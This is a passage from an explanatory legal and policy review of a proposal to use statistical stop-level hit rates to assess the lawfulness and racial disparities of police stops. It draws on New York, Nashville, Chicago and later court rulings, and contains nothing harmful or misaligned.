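Goel and colleagues answer that the law requires an officer to have reasonable suspicion of a particular person, and that a wish to deter everyone else cannot take its place. They acknowledge that when an officer has reasonable suspicion, also wishing to deter others does not make the stop illegal. But they consider using stops for deterrence contrary to the spirit of *Terry*, in which the Supreme Court warned about the harm done by stops meant to display police power. They argue that, at a minimum, a department that uses stops to deter crime should say so publicly and defend the policy.

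This answer does not address whether stops reduce crime. If they did, a city might want to make as many as the law allows. New York's experience suggests that most of its stops did little to reduce crime. Police reported nearly 700,000 stops in 2011 and 12,404 in 2016, a fall of 98%, while serious crime held steady, according to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. Officers don't report every stop, but even if they reported only half in 2016, the number of stops still fell by about 96%.

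A comparison of years cannot rule out that crime would have fallen further if the stops had continued. But other evidence also suggests that such stops do little to reduce crime. Mummolo found no jump in homicides after the 2013 order, and Abrams and colleagues found that stops did not reduce crime, at least in the short run. When Texas sent many more troopers to the border region in 2014, stops and searches rose dramatically but the hit rate barely changed, which suggests that the extra searches did not discourage people from carrying contraband. Mummolo also cites a 2016 study by MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, which concluded that sending more police to high-crime blocks in New York helped reduce crime, but that most of the stops contributed little.

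### Nashville and Chicago

Nashville police greatly reduced their traffic stops after outside researchers questioned the benefits. In 2012, they stopped drivers up to ten times as often per resident as police in similar cities, because they believed that stops for minor violations prevented serious crime. In 2017, they stopped black drivers 68% more often than white drivers for violations such as broken taillights and expired license plates. After adjusting for differences between neighborhoods, the gap was 37%.

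Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared stops and crime week by week in small areas of the city. If stops prevented crime, crime should have been lower than usual in weeks with unusually many stops, but it was not. Some of the same researchers published their findings in 2018, and by then community groups had been campaigning against the stops for years. The department then cut its traffic stops to about 56,000 in 2019, nearly 80% fewer than in 2017, and crime did not rise. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues credit both the research and the campaign for the cut, and it is impossible to tell how much the research would have achieved alone.

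The Chicago Police Department agreed to reform its pedestrian stops in a 2015 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois. Reported pedestrian stops fell from about 600,000 in 2015 to about 100,000 in 2016, but traffic stops rose from about 100,000 in 2015 to nearly 600,000 in 2019. By then, most traffic stops were for equipment, license plate or registration violations, and police stopped black drivers at more than five times the rate for white drivers, relative to population. When researchers combined both kinds of stops, they found that the rate for each racial group was roughly back to its level before the settlement. They found a similar pattern in Philadelphia.

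Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider it likely that Chicago police deliberately replaced one kind of stop with the other, though the timing does not prove it. A Terry score could make such a switch more tempting, because an officer needs only a traffic violation to stop a driver. A department that cuts weak pedestrian stops would therefore also have to monitor its traffic stops.

### Supervision in New York

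New York police still report few stops for the city's size. In 2019, they reported 4.65 a day per million residents, or about 14,000 that year. But Mylan Denerstein (2026), the court's independent monitor, wrote in the *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* that the department still does not fully comply with the 2013 order in *Floyd*. Audits in 2025 found that officers had failed to report 29% of their stops, down from 39% in 2024.

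In the *Thirty-Second Report* (August 2026), Denerstein judged 91% of reported stops in the last quarter of 2025 lawful, along with 76% of frisks and 75% of searches. When officers acted on their own observations instead of a call or a witness, only 83% of stops and 63% of frisks were judged lawful. A Terry score would affect these stops most. Powelson reports in *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* (2026) that specialized patrol units performed worse than regular patrol officers in every category and disproportionately stopped black and Hispanic New Yorkers.

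Lawful stops also led to an arrest more often, 38% of the time compared with 5% for unlawful stops. Part of this gap arises because stops that follow a call are more likely to be lawful and to end in an arrest. Among stops that officers began on their own, the figures were 18% and 8%, though the sample included fewer than 30 unlawful stops of this kind.

Either proposal would depend on supervisors to enforce it, and New York's supervisors rarely object to a stop. In the same quarter, they judged only 2% of stops unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 9% unlawful. Pressure from senior officials has helped only briefly. They summoned commanders from southern Brooklyn in December 2024 to explain failures that included unreported stops, and again in January 2025. By March, the commanders had disciplined or reassigned officers who kept breaking the rules, and a review found only two encounters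 with missing paperwork. In January 2026, senior officials summoned the commanders a fourth time because they were again failing to discipline officers who repeatedly broke the rules.

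## What does the article ask of courts, and how have courts and scholars answered?

Goel and colleagues want courts to use stop-level hit rates (SHRs) in discrimination cases, to help show that race was a reason for a stop, and in Fourth Amendment cases, to help judges decide whether an officer had enough suspicion. Existing law allows both uses, but Goel and colleagues think these estimates would matter more if courts also judged street stops as police programs.

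### A weak stop as evidence of bias

People who claim discrimination usually have to connect race to their own stop. In *Floyd*, only one of the twelve people who testified about their stops, Cornelio McDonald, did so. Judge Scheindlin found that police had stopped him while ignoring people in the same place who were not black and were behaving no differently, a comparison that few people can produce.

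Goel and colleagues suggest that a very low SHR could sometimes take its place. If nothing the officer recorded made a weapon likely, something else, possibly race, may explain the stop. They give the example of a black or Hispanic person stopped on weak evidence on the Upper West Side, a mostly white neighborhood where officers usually want strong evidence before stopping anyone. They write that perhaps the government should then have to prove that race was not the reason. Courts already shift the burden this way in employment and jury selection cases.

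But police stop white people on weak evidence too, so a low SHR may only mean the officer was careless. McDonald's case is also a problem for the argument, because the SHR of his stop was 4%, above the 3% average for weapon stops. A court would have seen no sign in that figure of the discrimination that Scheindlin found.

### The "high-crime area" defense

Police departments often explain racial disparities by saying that they patrol high-crime areas more aggressively and that many of these areas have mostly minority residents. The Justice Department accepted this explanation in its 2014 guidelines, provided that "reliable, empirical data" supported it. Goel and colleagues answer that location cannot fully explain the disparities, because even within the same area, stops of white people nearly always had the higher hit rate.

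This is a good reply to a department that blames location alone, but it doesn't prove a double standard, because of the problem of infra-marginality. Goel and colleagues add that a department whose policy requires less suspicion in some neighborhoods should have to explain and justify that policy.

Later research further weakened the defense. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (2019), Ben Grunwald and Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert in *Floyd*, examined more than two million New York stops from 2007 to 2012. Officers had labeled almost every block in the city a high-crime area at some point, and their labels had almost no correlation with actual crime rates. The area's racial make-up and the officer's identity predicted the label better than crime did. A court that accepts an officer's word that an area is high-crime may therefore be accepting a judgment already influenced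 by race.

### Ignoring the findings

Goel and colleagues also argue that a department's response to such research can be evidence of intent. Suppose outside researchers show a police chief that dropping certain stops would spare many black residents and that officers would still find almost as many weapons. If the chief changes nothing, a court might infer that the department does not mind the racial burden, or even wants it. Nashville's police would have a good defense against such a claim because they cut their traffic stops after outside researchers questioned them.

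The obstacle is that knowing about a racial effect does not amount to intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" an effect from acting "in spite of" it. A chief who knows about a disparity and tolerates it to fight crime acts lawfully under that test. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the Supreme Court and most lower courts have refused to find liability on this basis outside employment law.

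Goel and his coauthors see signs of greater openness in three trial court rulings, but these offer limited support. The rulings date from 2003 to 2005 and concerned an environmental agency, a school district and food stamps. In the last two, and apparently in the first, the judges only allowed the claims to proceed and did not find discrimination. One judge allowed the claim to proceed "albeit reluctantly". Scheindlin's finding that New York's senior officials had been deliberately indifferent to discrimination is a better precedent, though she had much more evidence than an ignored statistical report.

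The argument is more persuasive if courts treat the research as one piece of evidence about motive. A department that says it is looking for weapons has trouble explaining why it keeps making stops that almost never turn up any. It could reply that the stops deter crime, and a court would then have to decide whether the department really believed that. Departments might also avoid liability by keeping worse records or refusing to share them with researchers.

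### How much suspicion is enough?

The Fourth Amendment argument avoids the question of motive. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court said that judges must rely on common sense about human behavior because they lack empirical studies of what makes a person suspicious. Goel and colleagues reply that the SHR begins to fill that gap. To illustrate, they estimated the chance of finding a weapon in four of the stops from *Floyd*:

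| Person stopped | Date | Main reasons on the form | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Almonor | March 2010 | Fits description, furtive movements | 3% |
| Cornelio McDonald | December 2009 | Suspicious bulge | 4% |
| Nicholas Peart | August 2006 | Fits description, suspicious bulge, witness report | 1% |
| David Ourlicht | January 2008 | Suspicious bulge | 4% |

Scheindlin ruled all four stops unlawful. Goel and colleagues see a "straightforward argument" that if a 3% chance of finding a weapon was too low in Almonor's case, every weapon stop with a lower chance was also unlawful. This argument would cover about 80% of the weapon stops in 2011 and 2012.

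The inference is weak, because Scheindlin did not rule on probabilities. She heard testimony about what happened, while the model's estimates rely on what the officer wrote on the form. If she believed only part of what the officer wrote, she was ruling on weaker grounds than those used for the 3% estimate. The article also gives no estimates for the stops that she did not find unlawful. If some of those had estimates of 2%, the proposed 3% threshold would make little sense.

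The estimates for the four stops are also less secure than those for stops in 2011 and 2012, because the researchers tested the model on those years and none of the four stops comes from them. Peart's stop was in 2006, before any of the stops used to fit the model, and the model uses the year as a predictor. His estimate is the lowest of the four, although most judges would think a witness report and a matching description add to suspicion.

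### Searching for a threshold

The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for reasonable suspicion. It has said only that the standard is "considerably" less demanding than a more-likely-than-not standard, which puts it well below 50%. Goel and colleagues look for guidance in four cases.

The Supreme Court upheld an immigration checkpoint that found deportable people in 0.1% of passing cars, and a sobriety checkpoint with a hit rate of 1.6%. But officers at these highway checkpoints stopped cars under fixed rules, and the Court stressed that the intrusion was slight. Street stops are more intrusive and give officers more room for abuse, so Goel and colleagues think these rates are probably too low to justify a street stop.

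Justice Antonin Scalia came closer to setting a threshold for stops based on suspicion in his dissent in *Navarette v. California* (2014). He suggested that a single traffic violation could justify suspicion of drunk driving only if at least 1 in 20 drivers who committed it were drunk. More than 80% of New York's weapon stops would fail that standard. But his dissent is not binding, and he was discussing only one kind of evidence for one crime.

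The highest figure comes from *Anderson v. Cornejo*, the case about customs searches at O'Hare airport. Judge Easterbrook wrote that finding contraband on 27.6% of the black women strip-searched was "not to be sneezed at". We can infer little from that rate about the minimum for a street stop, since a strip search is far more intrusive and should require more evidence. The 90 plaintiffs had also undergone several kinds of search, which Easterbrook listed as pat-downs, strip searches, x-rays and body-cavity inspections.

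His method is more useful than his number. He compared the hit rate with a guess that about 0.1% of black women returning from abroad were smuggling. On those figures, the inspectors chose people who were nearly 280 times as likely to have contraband as the average traveler. The same comparison could be made for street stops. If 1% of the people on a block carry illegal weapons, officers whose stops find weapons 1% of the time do no better than chance. Goel and colleagues mention this approach only in a footnote. It would require an estimate of how many people carry weapons, which stop records cannot provide.

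A court would also have to deal with the model's use of race, which on average gives a black person a lower estimate than a white person in the same circumstances. With a 3% threshold, the same behavior in the same place could justify stopping a white person but not a black person. A court could require a model that leaves out race, but that would change the estimates.

### Objections to numbers

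Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2012) that a numerical standard could make judges less likely to consider what police have left out of a search warrant request. Police tell the judge what supports the request and may omit what doesn't. Goel and colleagues reply that judges reviewing street stops don't seem to give much thought to missing information now, and that more rigor would do more good than harm.

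Almonor's stop gives Kerr some support. The 3% estimate leaves out the suspicious bulge that the computerized form wrongly listed, and including it would probably have raised the estimate. It took a trial, with the officer under oath, to establish that the bulge should not count. A judge using the SHR would still need to question the facts that went into it.

In *Hassle* (2015), Jane Bambauer argued that the real value of *individualized* suspicion is to limit how often police bother innocent people, which a hit rate does not measure. Police found a weapon in 3% of New York's weapon stops in 2011 and 2012, and found none in about 280,000. If a better model raised the hit rate to 10% but police then made a million stops, they would find no weapon in 900,000. Bambauer would therefore have courts consider the number of innocent people affected as well as the strength of suspicion. Goel and colleagues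 could easily accept this as a supplement to the SHR, since they also want courts to look at the whole program.

Emily Berman raised a more basic objection in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020). She argued that even an accurate computer prediction should not by itself count as individualized suspicion, because the law requires someone to weigh all the circumstances and a model uses only the facts its designers chose. This is a strong objection to letting police stop people because of a score. It is weaker when a court uses a low estimate to question a stop an officer has already made, since the officer can still describe facts the model left out.

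### Judging the program

The largest change that Goel and colleagues propose comes from Tracey Meares, the Yale law professor who, with Bernard Harcourt, had earlier suggested random stops. In *Terry*, an officer watched three men for several minutes, suspected that they were about to rob a store, and stepped in. Meares points out in *Programming Errors* that most of New York's stops were nothing like this. The police department decided to stop large numbers of people in certain areas to prevent crime, and the yearly number of stops rose from 160,851 in 2003 to 685,724 in 2011.

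Reviewing such stops one at a time can hide what the police are doing. Fagan counted at least 69% of the stops as legally justified on the face of the forms, so a judge who reviewed only a few might conclude that officers usually had legal grounds. Meares argues that the records as a whole show police stopping people who might be offenders, not investigating particular crimes. The young men of color who make up most of those stopped experience this as a program aimed at them as a group.

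Courts already review checkpoints as programs. They weigh the importance of the goal, how well the program serves it, the burden on the public, and whether a less objectionable method would work. Goel and colleagues want courts to review street stops the same way and to count disparate impact as one of the harms. The Supreme Court refused in *Whren* to consider officers' motives under the Fourth Amendment, partly because motives are hard to establish. Courts can assess disparate impact without examining motives, though only for a program and not for a single stop. Disparate impact would not automatically make a program unlawful, since Goel and colleagues accept that it is sometimes a necessary evil.

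*Terry* itself offers some support. The Court wrote in a footnote that the resentment a practice arouses in a community is relevant to how serious an intrusion it is. This is probably the article's most promising legal idea, because it would let courts consider racial disparities without proof that anyone intended them.

A balancing test also has drawbacks. If courts weigh a program's harms, they must weigh its benefits too, so a city could defend its stops with evidence that they save lives. Meares wants courts to take effectiveness seriously, but Scheindlin refused to consider whether New York's stops reduced crime, on the ground that effectiveness can't make an unconstitutional practice constitutional. The checkpoint cases allow police to stop people without individual suspicion, so a court that borrowed their reasoning would need to keep requiring such suspicion for street stops.

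### The response since 2017

The article's own authors and their colleagues have done the research that most directly takes up its method. Gaebler and Goel cite its findings, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues extended the calculation to frisks. They also proposed a way to identify "similarly situated" people, the comparison that *Armstrong* requires, by matching people on their estimated risk. Other work shares only the subject, such as Andrew Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), which is about discrimination by software that police use to predict crime.

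No prominent court ruling appears to have relied on an SHR, and a recent case suggests that it would be hard to persuade judges to do so. In December 2020, police in Richmond, Virginia, tried to stop Keith Moore because his car had the same temporary license number as two others they had stopped that evening. He fled and crashed, and they found a gun in the car. Moore had a felony conviction, so prosecutors charged him with possessing the gun illegally.

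In *United States of America v. Keith Rodney Moore* (2024), Moore's lawyers argued that Richmond police singled out black drivers. Their expert, Eli Coston, examined about 2,500 traffic stops from the second half of 2020. Black drivers accounted for 77% of the stops and white drivers for 14%, in a city with roughly equal numbers of black and white residents. Judge John Gibney of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found no evidence of bad faith by the four officers. But he inferred a discriminatory purpose from the statistics and the city's history of segregation, and dismissed the charge.

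A federal appeals court unanimously reversed Gibney in August 2025. Judge Paul Niemeyer (2025) required "clear evidence" of discrimination in *United States v. Keith Moore*, a higher standard than Gibney had applied. He faulted Coston for not estimating how many of the city's drivers were black or adjusting for factors such as crime in the area. The historical evidence stopped in 1989. Niemeyer also noted that courts had rejected claims based on starker figures, including some in which every defendant was black.

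An SHR analysis could have met several of these objections, because it needs no count of drivers and adjusts for location. Niemeyer also feared that accepting the Richmond figures would require courts to dismiss every case that began with a stop of a black driver. SHR estimates differ from stop to stop, so they would not have that effect. But they would not have helped Moore, because the officers had good reason to think his license tag was fake.

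Better statistics would not have overcome the court's main objection either. Niemeyer held that the question was why these officers stopped this driver, and that Gibney had wrongly turned it into a "programmatic challenge" better suited to a legislature. In criminal cases, the ruling comes close to rejecting the approach Goel and colleagues recommend, but it leaves more room for civil suits against a department's policies, like *Floyd*.

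Since 2015, three appeals courts have made it easier to obtain police records by holding that people who accuse the police of selective enforcement need not meet the full *Armstrong* test. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, a defendant needs "something more than mere speculation", which can still be hard to show. Keenon Green, charged after an online sex-trafficking sting in San Diego, found six similar federal cases over about ten years. All seven defendants, including Green, were black men. The courts refused his request for records, and the trial judge called the sample too small. In an April 2026 request for Supreme Court review, Green's lawyer objected that only the government had the records that could make the sample larger (Barr, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

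Federal policy now disfavors discrimination claims based on statistics. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing rules against disparate impact a low priority. The next month the Justice Department dropped its police cases in Louisville and Minneapolis, accusing the previous administration of confusing statistical disparities with intentional discrimination. In December it repealed its own rules against disparate impact by organizations that receive its funding, which include many police departments. These actions made the federal government much less likely to bring a case like the one against the Alamance County sheriff, though they did not change the constitutional standard.

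Some states have moved the other way. In *Commonwealth v. Long* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a driver need only point to circumstances that reasonably suggest a stop was based on race. The state must then show that it was not. This resembles the burden shift that Goel and colleagues suggested, but the court adopted it partly because defendants had found statistical proof too hard to obtain.

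California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020, lets defendants challenge a prosecution without proving intentional discrimination. It covers bias by police officers, and defendants can use statistics to show disparities in charging and sentencing. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a state appeals court held that a man arrested after a traffic stop needed only a plausible factual basis to request records under the Act. California also requires its police to record details of every stop, so defendants there may be better able than most to use an estimate like the SHR.
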